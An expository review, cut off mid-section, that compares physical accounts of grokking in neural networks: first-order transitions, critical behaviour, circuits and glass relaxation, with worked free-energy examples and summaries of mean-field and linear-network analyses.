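# Physical accounts of grokking: first-order transition, criticality, circuits and glass relaxation, and whether they can be compared

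## Grokking and the physics vocabulary used to describe it

Grokking is a rise in a neural network's test accuracy long after the network has fitted its training data. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of the network's error on a set of training examples. The experimenter keeps a separate set of test examples out of training. Accuracy on the two sets usually rises together. In grokking, training accuracy reaches nearly 100% early, but test accuracy stays near the level of guessing for a long time before it rises, often to nearly 100%.

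Because the rise in test accuracy can look abrupt, researchers have borrowed the language of phase transitions, the changes of state that occur when water boils or heated iron loses its magnetism. They disagree about whether grokking is a phase transition and, if so, which kind.

### The original observation

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in missing entries in tables for operations such as addition or division modulo 97. In their best-known run, they trained on half of the division table. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely changed before step 100,000 and was nearly perfect only around step 1,000,000. Test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling again, so anyone who stopped the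 run in that period would have seen ordinary overfitting.

"Late" describes this run better than "sudden" because the rise took up roughly nine tenths of the training time. It looks steep mainly because such curves usually have a logarithmic time axis.

The delay depends strongly on how much of the table is used for training. For a table of permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that near 25–30% of the data, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. At that rate, training on 25% instead of 30% makes the wait five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training data hardly changed. With large training sets, the two accuracy curves ran close together, with little delay. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalized within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table.

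### The standard experiment

Most later work uses modular addition, in which the network receives two numbers a and b and must predict (a + b) mod p, the remainder after dividing their sum by the modulus p. With p = 97, the pair (60, 50) has the answer 13. There are 97² = 9,409 possible pairs. The experimenter trains the network on a random fraction f of them, called the training fraction, and tests it on the rest. Each number enters as a separate symbol, so the input contains no information about which numbers are consecutive, such as 50 and 51. A random guess is right about 1% of the time.

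By default, Power and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights (not counting the embeddings that represent the symbols) for up to 100,000 steps, with a weight decay of 1. Weight decay is a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero during training. It matters because it keeps moving the weights after the network fits its training data, when there is little left to gain from a better fit. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) still uses this setup, with p = 97 and f = 0.5. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) keeps the modulus, the even split and the weight decay in a transformer of about 290,000 parameters, where four of six operations grok.

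Weight decay is popular, but it is unclear how essential it is to grokking. In the original experiments, it more than halved the data a network needed, compared with most other interventions. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), which varies depth, architecture and activation function under matched training conditions, identifies it as the dominant influence on whether and when grokking occurs. Yet the well-known division run used no weight decay, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) derives grokking without it in an analytically solvable model. Training length partly explains the discrepancy, since the division run would have counted as a failure at the usual limit of 100,000 steps.

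The timing of the rise also varies from one random seed to the next. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) fine-tunes a 12,000-parameter model on modular sums written as text. In each of ten seeds, the loss on unseen sums stays at the level of guessing and then collapses, after between about 320 and 760 passes through the data. An average of those ten runs would slope gently even though each run drops sharply, so the steepness of a published curve depends partly on the runs averaged to make it.

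### Grokking outside modular arithmetic

Delayed generalization does not require a transformer, or even a neural network. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) induced it in models trained on images, language and molecules. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth functions. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) reports grokking-like delays in image classifiers and small language models, and finds that a training method favouring flat regions of the loss shortens them.

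Grokking is harder to identify in large language models during pre-training on raw text, because they train on most of their data only once and have no natural test set. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They found that groups of training examples reached a stable low loss at different times, and that scores on related benchmark questions improved later. They call this local grokking, and found no single moment at which the whole model generalized. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that this definition uses only training loss, and that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the delay may not come from pre-training.

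In their own study, Muckatira and colleagues used pairs of sentences in which only one sentence is grammatical. They sorted the pairs by whether the decisive phrase had appeared word for word in the training text, and then trained models of 35 to 130 million parameters. For five grammatical phenomena, accuracy on phrases from the training text passed 80% before accuracy on the others did. In the main model, which has 60 million parameters, the lag exceeded what random splits of the same size produced in at least two of three seeds. A sixth phenomenon showed no lag, and they dropped it from the main analysis. The lag is real, but it is between two rising curves. The criterion does not require the first curve to have stayed near 100% for a long time, as it does in modular addition, and the physical accounts of grokking mostly concern the modular case or still simpler models.

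### Phases, free energy and barriers

Physicists cannot track every molecule in a body of water, so they describe it by a few bulk quantities. An order parameter is a measured quantity whose value tells two phases apart. For example, density separates liquid water from vapour, and net magnetization separates magnetic from non-magnetic iron. A control parameter is a quantity, such as temperature, that the experimenter varies to move between phases. For a neural network, training fraction, noise and weight decay can all serve as control parameters. The choice of order parameter is more open, because although test accuracy is the obvious candidate, several of the physical accounts use a property of the weights or of the network's internal activity.

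The free energy of a bulk state is the negative logarithm of its probability, so the most probable state has the lowest free energy. It combines two things. Ice has a lower energy than liquid water, but the molecules of the liquid have far more possible arrangements, and temperature sets how much each counts. In a network the loss plays the part of energy, and the volume of weight settings that produce a given behaviour plays the part of the number of arrangements. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, give the trade-off in a form that holds for many training examples n. The free energy of a region of weight space is approximately

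n L + λ log n + constant,

where L is the lowest loss in the region and λ is larger when fewer weight settings come close to that loss. With few examples, a region with high loss and small λ can have the lower free energy. As n grows the first term overtakes the second, and regions with low loss win even if they are small.

Very pure water can stay liquid well below 0 °C, although ice then has the lower free energy. The surface of a tiny ice crystal raises the free energy more than its interior lowers it, so the water must pass through a barrier of improbable intermediate states before freezing can spread. The supercooled liquid is metastable, meaning that it persists through small disturbances even though a more probable state exists beyond the barrier.

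Boiling and freezing are first-order transitions. The order parameter jumps because a different minimum of the free energy becomes the lowest. When iron is heated to about 770 °C, its magnetization shrinks to zero without a jump, while patches of aligned atoms form and dissolve on ever larger scales. This is a continuous, or second-order, transition, and in an infinite system the fluctuations diverge at the transition point.

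Some rapid changes are not phase transitions. Water heated at a pressure above about 221 bar goes from a liquid-like to a gas-like density without boiling. The change can be quick, but it stays smooth however large the tank is. Physicists call this a crossover.

A glass, such as window glass, forms when a melt cools too fast for its molecules to reach their equilibrium arrangement and solidifies in a disordered state. At suitable temperatures, it drifts slowly towards more stable arrangements, a process called relaxation. The material is out of equilibrium from the start, and the delay comes from how slowly it can rearrange itself. Relaxation does not require one minimum to replace another as the lowest.

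### A worked example

A polynomial in the order parameter m is enough to produce a first-order transition:

F(m) = a m²/2 − b m⁴/4 + c m⁶/6, with b = c = 1.

Here a is the control parameter and m = 0 is the disordered phase. Since F has the same value at m and −m, positive values of m suffice. The slope of F is zero where

m (a − m² + m⁴) = 0, so either m = 0 or m² = (1 ± √(1 − 4a))/2.

The plus sign gives a second minimum, and the minus sign gives the top of the barrier between that minimum and m = 0. The square root is real only for a ≤ 0.25, so above this value the disordered phase is the only one. At a = 0.25 a second minimum appears at m ≈ 0.71, but it is metastable because it lies higher than the minimum at m = 0. The two minima are level when F(m) and its slope are both zero at the second minimum, which gives m² = 3/4 and a = 3/16 = 0.1875. At that point the equilibrium value of m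 jumps from 0 to about 0.87.

| a | Second minimum at m | F at second minimum (F = 0 at m = 0) | F at top of barrier | Lowest state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | none | – | – | m = 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.71, just appearing | 0.021 | 0.021 | m = 0 |
| 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.012 | 0.015 | m = 0 |
| 0.1875 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.010 | both equal |
| 0.10 | 0.94 | −0.036 | 0.003 | m = 0.94 |
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.083 | 0 | m = 1 |

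Between a = 0.1875 and a = 0 the disordered phase is metastable, like supercooled water. At a = 0 the barrier disappears and m = 0 becomes unstable. A system that cannot cross barriers would therefore stay at m = 0 until a falls to 0, then jump to m = 1. As a rises again, the system would stay in the ordered phase until a = 0.25, where m would drop from 0.71 to 0. This dependence on history is called hysteresis, and experimenters look for it as a sign of a first-order transition.

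If the quartic term is positive instead, the sixth-power term is no longer needed to keep m finite, and F(m) = a m²/2 + m⁴/4 is enough. The only minimum is at m = 0 for a ≥ 0. For negative a it moves to m = √(−a), so m is 0.01 at a = −0.0001 and 0.1 at a = −0.01, with no jump and no barrier. The power ½ is an example of a critical exponent. The curvature of F at m = 0 equals a, so F becomes flat there at the transition and fluctuations grow without limit. In the first-order case the curvature at m = 0 is still 0.1875 when the two minima are equally deep, so the transition is not preceded by unlimited growth in fluctuations around m = 0.

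### Why a steep curve at one size proves little

For a system of V units, the probability of observing the value m is proportional to exp(−V F(m)). *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) uses an expression of this type, with the number of inputs to the network as the large factor. The larger V is, the more a barrier matters. At a = 0.1875, the barrier in the worked example is 1/96 high. With 96 units, the state at the top is about 37% as probable as either minimum, and the system moves back and forth between the minima. With 960 units the ratio falls to about 1 in 22,000, and with 9,600 it falls to about 1 in 10⁴³.

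The jump itself depends on V in the same way. Close to a = 0.1875, lowering a by a small amount δ multiplies the odds of the ordered phase by about exp(0.375 V δ). The average of m therefore changes over a window of roughly 2.7/V: about 0.027 for 100 units and 0.00027 for 10,000. The window closes completely only when V is infinite. At any finite size the average is a smooth function of a, and a true singularity never occurs, in a kettle or in a network. (A kettle holds so many molecules that the distinction has no practical importance there.)

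A curve that rises within a window of 0.01 could come from a first-order transition with about 270 units, or from a crossover whose window is 0.01 at every size. Repeating the measurement at several sizes would distinguish them, because only the transition's window keeps narrowing as the size grows. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticize much of the grokking literature for omitting this test. They apply two standard measures of fluctuations between runs, the Binder cumulant and the susceptibility, to networks trained with different moduli. They chose the modulus as the "size", but one could also enlarge the network or the number of its inputs.

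### A transition in time and a transition in a control parameter

The word "transition" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean a change during training, where test accuracy rises at some step with the network, data and settings fixed. In machine learning, "phase change" often just means an S-shaped curve of this kind. In statistical physics, "transition" usually means a change in the final state as a control parameter varies. For example, one trains many networks to completion at different values of f and checks whether their final states differ abruptly on either side of some threshold.

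Chen and colleagues show, in a small network that does not grok, that the most probable arrangement of weights can change without a matching jump during training. The network compresses six inputs into two dimensions and reconstructs them, and its weights form the corners of polygons. As the number of training examples grows, the most probable arrangement changes from a pentagon to a hexagon, at about 600 examples in theory and between 600 and 700 in their sampling. Their training runs jumped between other arrangements, but never from pentagon to hexagon. A barrier or a long distance in weight space can stop training from following a change in the most probable arrangement, and they conclude that the two kinds of transition have no necessary relation. They do conjecture that each jump during training has a counterpart among the changes in the most probable arrangement.

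A limit on training time can make a change in how fast networks generalize look like a change in the state they finally reach. Power and colleagues plot the best accuracy reached within 100,000 steps against the training fraction, and the plot shows a threshold below which networks fail to generalize. But the time to generalize rises by 40–50% with each percentage point of data removed. If that rate held, training for ten times as many steps would lower the apparent threshold by about six percentage points. A threshold that depends on the number of training steps is evidence about speed, but not yet about the final state. Rubin and colleagues avoid the problem by studying networks that have reached equilibrium, and Bi and colleagues reduce it by measuring only the late, settled part of each run.

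### The four accounts

Bi and colleagues sort the physical descriptions of grokking into four pictures, which they call incompatible. In the first-order account, Rubin and colleagues calculate that the free energy of neurons in a network at equilibrium gains a new minimum, aligned with the task, once the amount of data, the noise or the network's width crosses a threshold. In the critical account, grokking occurs close to a continuous transition, where learning slows as a control parameter approaches its threshold. In the circuit account, which is based on taking trained networks apart, grokking results from the steady growth of an identifiable component that uses periodic waves to compute modular addition and begins to form well before test accuracy changes. In the glass account, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, compare fitting the training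 data to rapid cooling and the later generalization to slow relaxation. They report no barrier between the two states, which they take as evidence against a first-order transition.

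## A first-order transition in two-layer networks at equilibrium

The first-order account rests on a calculation by Rubin and colleagues about networks with one hidden layer. They work out what the weights look like once training has run long enough for their statistics to stop changing, but do not follow the network through training. The calculation is possible because they use a kind of noisy training whose final distribution of weights has a simple formula.

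### Noisy training as sampling

The method is Langevin dynamics, which physicists first used to describe particles jostled by a surrounding fluid. Each step moves the weights θ downhill and adds a random kick:

change in θ = −η ∇U(θ) + √(2Tη) ξ, with U(θ) = γ|θ|²/2 + loss.

Here η is the step size, γ is the strength of weight decay, and the loss is the sum of squared errors on the training set. The noise ξ is a fresh draw from a normal distribution for every weight, and the temperature T sets its size.

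To see where this process settles, take a single weight with probability density P(θ). The downhill drift carries probability at the rate −U′P, and the kicks spread it out at the rate −TP′. The density stops changing when the two cancel, which gives

P(θ) ∝ exp(−U(θ)/T).

The same formula holds for any number of weights.

Bayesian statistics leads to the same distribution. Suppose that each weight comes from a bell curve with variance T/γ, and that the targets equal the network's outputs plus noise with variance σ² = T/2. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of the weights before seeing the data by the probability of the data given the weights, and the product is again exp(−U/T). *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) sets out this correspondence term by term. A network trained this way for long enough is therefore a random draw from the Bayesian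 posterior, the distribution of weights given the data.

### From a whole network to one neuron

The network's output is ŷ(x) = Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x), where neuron i has input weights wᵢ, output weight aᵢ and activation function φ. Without data, each input weight has variance σ_w²/d and each output weight has variance σ_a²/N, where d is the number of inputs and N is the width. The posterior is hard to work with because the error depends on the combined output of all the neurons, so the best weights for one neuron depend on the weights of all the others.

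Rubin and colleagues remove this interaction with a mean-field approximation. They replace the shared error by its average,

t(x) = (y(x) − average ŷ(x)) / σ²,

where y(x) is the target. The replacement becomes exact as the width grows and the output weights shrink. A neuron with output weight a then contributes −N a²/(2σ_a²) + a Σ t(x) φ(w·x) to the log probability, with the sum running over the training examples. Averaging over a leaves a function of the neuron's input weights alone:

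S(w) = d|w|²/(2σ_w²) − (σ_a²/2N) [Σ t(x) φ(w·x)]².

S, which physicists call the action, is the negative log probability of one neuron's input weights. Weights with lower S are therefore more probable, just as bulk states with lower free energy are. The first term penalizes large weights, and the second lowers S when the neuron's output correlates with the network's remaining error.

The error t is not known in advance, because it depends on what the neurons do. The action determines how the neurons' weights are distributed, and this distribution determines the kernel, a table of how similarly the hidden layer responds to each pair of inputs:

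Q(x, x′) = σ_a² × average of φ(w·x) φ(w·x′).

The kernel in turn determines the predictions. If it responds to some component of the target with strength q, the network learns a fraction q/(q + σ²/n) of that component from n examples. The unlearned remainder is the error, which goes back into the action. A solution is an error that this calculation returns unchanged. In this approximation, the predictions depend on n and σ² only through n/σ², so reducing the noise has much the same effect as adding data.

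If the network is infinitely wide and the output weights have their usual scaling, the second term of the action vanishes. The kernel then keeps its initial form, and the network behaves as a Gaussian process. The network can learn features only outside that limit. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (2025), which proposes a different approximation, notes that this family of methods assumes the kernel of an individual network stays close to the average kernel.

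### Three phases and the droplet analogy

In both models that Rubin and colleagues study, the action is a large factor times a function that does not grow with the system. The factor is the number of inputs d in one model and the modulus p in the other, and it has the same role as the number of units V in the worked example above. In a large system, neurons therefore gather around the lowest minima of the action. As the amount of data increases or the noise falls, the network passes through three phases.

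With few data, the lowest minimum is at zero overlap with the task. Neurons scatter around it in a bell curve that widens in directions that help with the task, so the network learns features, but only gradually. With more data, a second minimum, away from zero, becomes as low as the first, and a neuron picked at random may be near either one. With still more data, the minimum at zero becomes negligible and all neurons are specialized.

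Rubin and colleagues compare the mixed phase to droplets in a vapour. When a piston slowly compresses water vapour, the pressure rises until liquid and vapour are equally favourable. If all the vapour then condensed at once, the pressure would collapse and the liquid would no longer be favourable. So only enough vapour condenses to keep the two states equally favourable, and this amount grows as the piston moves. In the network, the remaining error corresponds to the pressure. It favours specialization, and each neuron that specializes reduces it. If all the neurons specialized at once, the error would be too small to keep them specialized. Unlike droplets, specialized neurons have no positions in space and do not form clumps.

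Because of this feedback, the network's average output does not jump, even though each neuron has two separate states. The fraction of specialized neurons grows from zero, so the test error starts to fall at a sharp threshold but falls continuously. A continuous error curve therefore cannot rule out a first-order transition of this kind. Evidence for the transition has to come from the distribution of weights across neurons, which should have separate peaks.

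### A cubic teacher

In the first model, a network learns a function that the experimenters have written down, known as the teacher. The inputs x are lists of d random numbers, and the target depends on x only through its component z = w*·x along one fixed direction w*:

y = z + ε(z³ − 3z), with ε = −0.3.

The activation is the error function, an S-shaped curve that levels off for large inputs. The order parameter is a neuron's overlap with the teacher, m = w·w*. Once the sums over examples become averages over all possible inputs, the action depends on m alone:

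S(m) = d { m²/(2σ_w²) − (2u/π) (m²/K) (e₁ − 2e₃ m²/K)² }, with K = 1 + 2σ_w² + 2m².

Here e₁ and e₃ are the parts of the linear and cubic components that the network has yet to learn. They start at 1 and ε. The strength of the reward depends on a single combination of the settings, the effective interaction

u = n²σ_a²/(σ⁴dN).

The formula shows why a second minimum appears. For small m, the reward comes almost entirely from the linear component. A large overlap pushes a neuron into the flat parts of its S-curve, so its output bends in the same way as the teacher's cubic term. Since e₃ is negative, the last bracket then grows with m and adds to the reward. When u reaches about 30.2, this extra reward compensates for the larger weights, and new minima near m = 1 and m = −1 become as deep as the one at zero.

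To test this, Rubin and colleagues trained ensembles of 200 networks for 360,000 passes through the data, with at least four networks on each of 50 random datasets. The basic configuration had N = 700, n = 3,000 and d = 150. They repeated the experiment at an eighth, half and twice this scale, so the number of inputs ranged from about 53 to 212 and the width from about 88 to 1,400. They adjusted the other settings with scale to keep u the same at a given noise level.

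At high noise the networks learned only the linear component. Around σ² = 0.18 they began to learn the cubic one, and the onset became sharper as the scale increased. With the basic settings, σ² = 0.18 corresponds to the predicted threshold, u = 30.2. However, the experiments covered only σ² = 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3. These measurements can place the onset between 0.15 and 0.2, but the more precise value of 0.18 comes from the theoretical curve. The range of sizes is also modest, so a first-order transition should narrow only about fourfold from the smallest system to the largest, which is hard to see on a grid this coarse.

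The weight distributions are better evidence. Each ensemble at the basic scale supplies 140,000 neurons, enough to measure how rare a given overlap is. On both sides of the transition, the measured curves of −log P(m) approached the calculated ones as the scale grew, even at overlaps near 1, where neurons are rare. A crossover would not be expected to produce separate minima at the predicted positions, so the case for a first-order transition in this model's final state is good.

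A Gaussian process treats all cubic functions of 150 inputs alike, so it would need about half a million examples to learn this one. The networks began to learn it from 3,000, because the easy linear component had already drawn neurons towards the right direction. Rubin and colleagues conjecture that the number of examples a network needs grows in proportion to the number of inputs, d, rather than to d³.

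### Modular addition

The second model is closer to the standard grokking experiment. The network has one output for each possible answer, and its neurons square their inputs. Shifting either input number, or multiplying both by the same factor, doesn't change the structure of the task. When p is prime, these symmetries make all non-zero frequencies equivalent. The error then has the same shape as the target at every stage, so one number, r, describes it. r is 1 when the network has learned nothing and 0 when it has learned everything.

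The symmetries also explain why a network with a fixed kernel does badly. Its kernel gives equal weight to (p − 1)² patterns, only a few of which matter for addition. To distinguish them, the network needs a number of examples comparable to the size of the whole addition table.

Rubin and colleagues write each neuron's input weights as a sum of waves, one for each frequency. The action then splits into separate parts, one per frequency. Let Φ be the squared amplitude of the wave at one frequency, which is the same for both input numbers at the minima. Along that line the action is

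S(Φ) = p (Φ − gΦ² + hΦ³/3), with g = 2σ_a²p²r²/(Nσ⁴).

This is the polynomial of the worked example with Φ in place of m². The first term is ordinary weight decay, and the second is the reward for reducing the error. The third is an extra weight penalty of strength h that keeps the second from driving the weights to infinity. The reward is of higher order in the weights than weight decay, so Φ = 0 is always a minimum and the transition must be first-order. A second minimum appears at g = √h, and the two minima are equally deep at g = √(4h/3). Near the second minimum, the neuron's weights follow cosine waves, as they do in trained networks.

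They solved the equations for N = 1,000, p = 401 and h = 0.0001. The mixed phase runs from σ² ≈ 0.227 down to σ² ≈ 0.175, and r falls from 1 to about 0.7 across it. According to the formula, with r = 1 the two minima are equally deep at σ² ≈ 0.236, close to the reported start. Below that point, g must stay at its critical value, so r must shrink in proportion to σ². By σ² = 0.175, r should have fallen by 26%, fairly close to the roughly 30% they report.

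The location of the transition depends on the special penalty on the sixth power of the weights, whereas standard experiments use only ordinary weight decay. The threshold in σ² varies as h to the power −¼, so a penalty 100 times weaker would raise it by a factor of about 3.2. Rubin and colleagues kept the frequencies independent by choosing a penalty that acts on each one separately. They report that a more natural sixth-power penalty gave qualitatively similar results in an approximate treatment. A transition may therefore still occur under a different penalty, but its predicted location is specific to this one. The calculation becomes exact only in a limit where the width grows as the fourth power of the modulus.

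### How much of grokking the calculation covers

The analytical theory predicts that feature learning starts abruptly as the noise, the data or the width changes, but it contains neither the delay that defines grokking nor any gap between training and test error. In the cubic model, the theory replaces sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which makes training and test error identical. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that this removes the generalization side of grokking and keeps only the underlying feature learning. In the modular model, the training set contains all p² pairs, so none are left for testing.

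Training time does not appear either, and a barrier can keep a network from its most probable state for a very long time. With the modular settings above, when the two minima are equally deep, the barrier between them is about 10,000 in S. A neuron that starts near zero would not cross it by chance in any feasible run, so networks that grok modular addition must either face a much lower barrier or go around it. Rubin and colleagues solved the model's equations but did not train networks on it themselves. They noted that their solution agrees with the weights Andrey Gromov had found in networks trained on the same task.

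To connect the theory with real grokking, they also trained networks on the cubic teacher with a small training set. They used n = 600 examples, d = 150, a stronger cubic term (ε = −1.2) and σ² = 0.05, and trained 50 networks at each of three widths for 7 million passes. The width N was the control parameter. Because u is inversely proportional to N, reducing N from 2,800 to 1,400 and then 700 raised u from about 3.8 to 7.5 and 15. The threshold of 30.2 does not apply here because it depends on ε. As the networks became narrower, two new minima appeared in the measured −log P(m) and grew deeper. At N = 700, the test loss stayed flat or rose slightly for a long time and then dropped sharply. The narrower networks also kept improving on the cubic component of the test data after their progress on the training data had slowed.

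The experiment shows that specialized neurons and delayed generalization occur together in the same networks, which the theory alone could not show, but it doesn't show that one causes the other. A barrier would explain the delay if neurons stayed near m = 0 and then crossed one by one when the test loss fell. The experiment doesn't test this, because it compares weight distributions at different widths, not at different moments of a run. It also doesn't test how the transition sharpens with size, because the number of inputs stays at 150. As mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues found no barrier in a different network.

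### Why linear networks have a different transition

*Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Ziyin and Ueda, 2022) seems to conflict with this result. It proves that the transition is second-order in networks with one hidden layer and first-order in networks with two or more. The networks are linear, meaning that each neuron passes on a weighted sum of its inputs without applying a nonlinear function, and the control parameter is the weight-decay strength γ. The temperature is set to zero, so the free energy is the minimum of the loss plus the weight-decay penalty. The order parameter b measures the overall size of the weights.

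A simplified version of the loss contains the main idea. If all H + 1 layers of a network with H hidden layers have weights of size b, then, up to a constant,

loss = c₀ b^(2H+2) − c₁ s b^(H+1) + c₂ γ b²,

where s is the correlation between input and target and c₀, c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The middle term rewards learning, and the last is weight decay.

With one hidden layer, both of these terms are proportional to b². As γ falls, their sum changes sign, the minimum at b = 0 becomes unstable, and b grows from zero as the square root of the distance from the threshold, as in the continuous example earlier. With two hidden layers, the reward is proportional to b³. Close to b = 0, the weight decay term is always larger than the reward, so the origin remains a minimum while a second one forms elsewhere, and b jumps to the second minimum when it becomes the lower of the two. In their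 experiments, networks with no hidden layer had no transition, those with one had a continuous transition at γ ≈ 0.45, and those with two had a jump at γ ≈ 0.15.

The same reasoning explains the modular model of Rubin and colleagues. Their network has only one hidden layer, but its neurons square their inputs, so the reward again grows as a higher power of the weights than weight decay does. The nonlinearity has the same effect as extra depth in a linear network, so the two results are compatible.

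They nevertheless describe different transitions. When weight decay is above the threshold, Ziyin and Ueda's network outputs zero for every input, so it does not fit even its training data. A network about to grok has fitted its training data almost perfectly, so it cannot be in that phase. Ziyin and Ueda's transition also exists in a network of any size, because it concerns the lowest point of a loss function rather than the most probable state of many fluctuating neurons.

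Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, build on this work and add an estimate of time, which the equilibrium theory lacks. Their linear network has two hidden layers of ten neurons and can learn two features, a strong one and a weak one. They first trained it with enough weight decay to suppress the weak feature, then reduced the weight decay to a level at which, by their account, learning both features gives the lowest loss. The network went about 5,500 passes through the data without learning the weak feature, then learned it abruptly. When it started with neither feature, the total delay exceeded 10,000 passes.

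If random noise carries the network over a barrier, the logarithm of the waiting time should rise in proportion to the barrier divided by the effective temperature. In ordinary training, the noise comes from small batches of data, and the effective temperature is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Ersoy and Wiesner found this relationship to be nearly linear over a tenfold range of learning rates at a fixed batch size (R² = 0.991). The slope implies a barrier of about 0.15, about 50 times the 0.003 they calculated along the easiest path. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in a space of 170 weights.

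The experiment is good evidence that noise can free a trapped network after a long wait, but weaker evidence that this is what happens in grokking. From an ordinary random start, the same network learned both features in about ten passes, so the delay occurred only because the experimenters started the network in the trap. Networks in the standard grokking experiment start from random weights and still grok. In another run, with only 25 training examples, a gap between training and test error lasted about 1,500 passes. But the training error had also plateaued, and it fell at the same time as the test error, whereas in grokking the network has already fitted the training data before the test error falls.

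### Later mean-field theories

Göring and colleagues extended the theory of Rubin and colleagues and compared it with networks trained on another task. The networks had 512 neurons and received 35 inputs, each +1 or −1, and the target was the product of four of them. The theory predicted roughly how much data, or how little noise, the networks needed to start learning, but it greatly underestimated how fast the error fell past that point.

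They trace the failure to the mean-field step. In a trained network, only 9 of the 512 neurons aligned strongly with the target. A neuron that starts with slightly better alignment receives larger updates, so its lead grows. As it reduces the error, the updates to the other neurons shrink. The theory leaves out this competition because it draws all neurons from one distribution. Göring and colleagues revised the theory to learn a separate weight variance for each input, and it then closely matched the networks' errors. Having so few specialized neurons also weakens the assumption that every network's kernel is close to the average. If neurons specialized independently of one another, the number that did so would vary by about three between networks, or a third of the nine.

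Their work leaves the order of the transition open. In the limit of unlimited data, they prove that the network's average alignment with the target is zero above a critical noise level and has exactly one non-zero value below it. In their equations, this value grows from zero without a jump. This looks like a continuous transition, but the proof assumes that all neurons cluster around a single best set of weights, which rules out a mixed phase. The average alignment would also grow continuously in the first-order theory, as the share of specialized neurons increases. The handful of strongly aligned neurons among hundreds of idle ones looks more like droplets than a uniform shift, but Göring and colleagues did not test for two equally deep minima.

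A network can also generalize late without crossing any barrier, as Montanari and Wang (2026) show in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. They analyse gradient descent without added noise in two-layer networks, in a limit where the number of examples n grows in proportion to the number of inputs d. The network first follows the steep slopes of the loss, learning any directions they reveal, and then reaches a region where the slope is nearly zero. The loss there curves downwards along a direction aligned with the hidden structure of the task only if n/d is above a threshold, in which case the network slowly moves along that direction.

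For a single neuron learning the square of a hidden component of the input, they calculate a threshold of n/d ≈ 6.0, which matches the success rates of simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 inputs. In a run with 5,000 inputs and n/d = 17.5, the training loss fell first while the test loss stayed near its starting value, and the neuron found the hidden direction only later. Closer to the threshold, the downward curvature is weaker and the neuron takes longer to find this direction. They have proved the result about the curvature, and their simulations support the hypothesis that the curvature governs the later stages of training.

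In this picture the unlearned state becomes unstable, whereas in the modular model of Rubin and colleagues it remains a minimum at every noise level. Montanari and Wang's mechanism applies to directions that cannot be detected from the early slopes, such as the direction in a squared target. But the cubic teacher contains a linear term that makes its direction detectable from the start, so those networks find the direction early and learn the shape of the function along it later.

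## Critical behaviour in solvable linear classifiers

Montanari and Wang's network generalizes late without crossing a barrier, and much simpler models can do the same. With the usual loss functions, the training loss of a single-layer linear model is convex. A straight path between two weight settings therefore never passes over a hill, so no barrier can delay training. Two groups have nevertheless found delayed generalization in linear models that they solved mathematically. In each model, the delay can become arbitrarily long near some threshold. Both groups interpret this as critical behaviour, although the delays have different causes.

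### A single adjustable threshold

Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, reduce the problem to one adjustable number, a threshold b. Each example is a point x on a line, and the classifier calls it positive if it lies to the right of b. Positive examples lie to the right of ε and negative ones to the left of −ε, leaving a gap of width 2ε. The density of positive examples is e^(−(x − ε)) for x > ε, and the density of negative examples is its mirror image. Any b inside the gap classifies every example correctly.

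Gradient descent minimizes the average of ½(x − b − y)² over the training set, where the label y is +1 or −1. If both classes have equally many examples, the labels cancel and

db/dt = x̄ − b, so b(t) = x̄ + (b(0) − x̄) e^(−t),

where x̄ is the mean of all training inputs. The threshold approaches x̄ exponentially.

Suppose that b starts far to the right. The classifier then gets every negative example right, but misses the positive ones to the left of b. Its test error is

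E = ½(1 − e^(ε − b)) for b > ε, and 0 once b is inside the gap.

Just outside the gap, E is about (b − ε)/2, and b moves at speed ε − x̄. Shortly before the time t_ε at which b enters the gap,

E ≈ ½(ε − x̄)(t_ε − t).

The error falls linearly to zero and stays there. Žunkovič and Ilievski call this a second-order transition because the error does not jump, and give it a critical exponent of one because the error is proportional to the time left before it reaches zero.

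The training error reaches zero earlier, when b passes the smallest positive training example, x_min. Solving for the two times and subtracting gives

delay = ln[(x_min − x̄)/(ε − x̄)].

The published formula has ε + x_min in place of x_min; the two agree if the published x_min is measured from the edge of the gap. With ε = 0.1 and x_min = 0.3, the delay is about 3.0 for x̄ = 0.09 and about 7.6 for x̄ = 0.0999. One unit is the time in which b covers about 63% of its remaining distance to x̄. If x̄ is larger than ε, b stops outside the gap and the test error never reaches zero.

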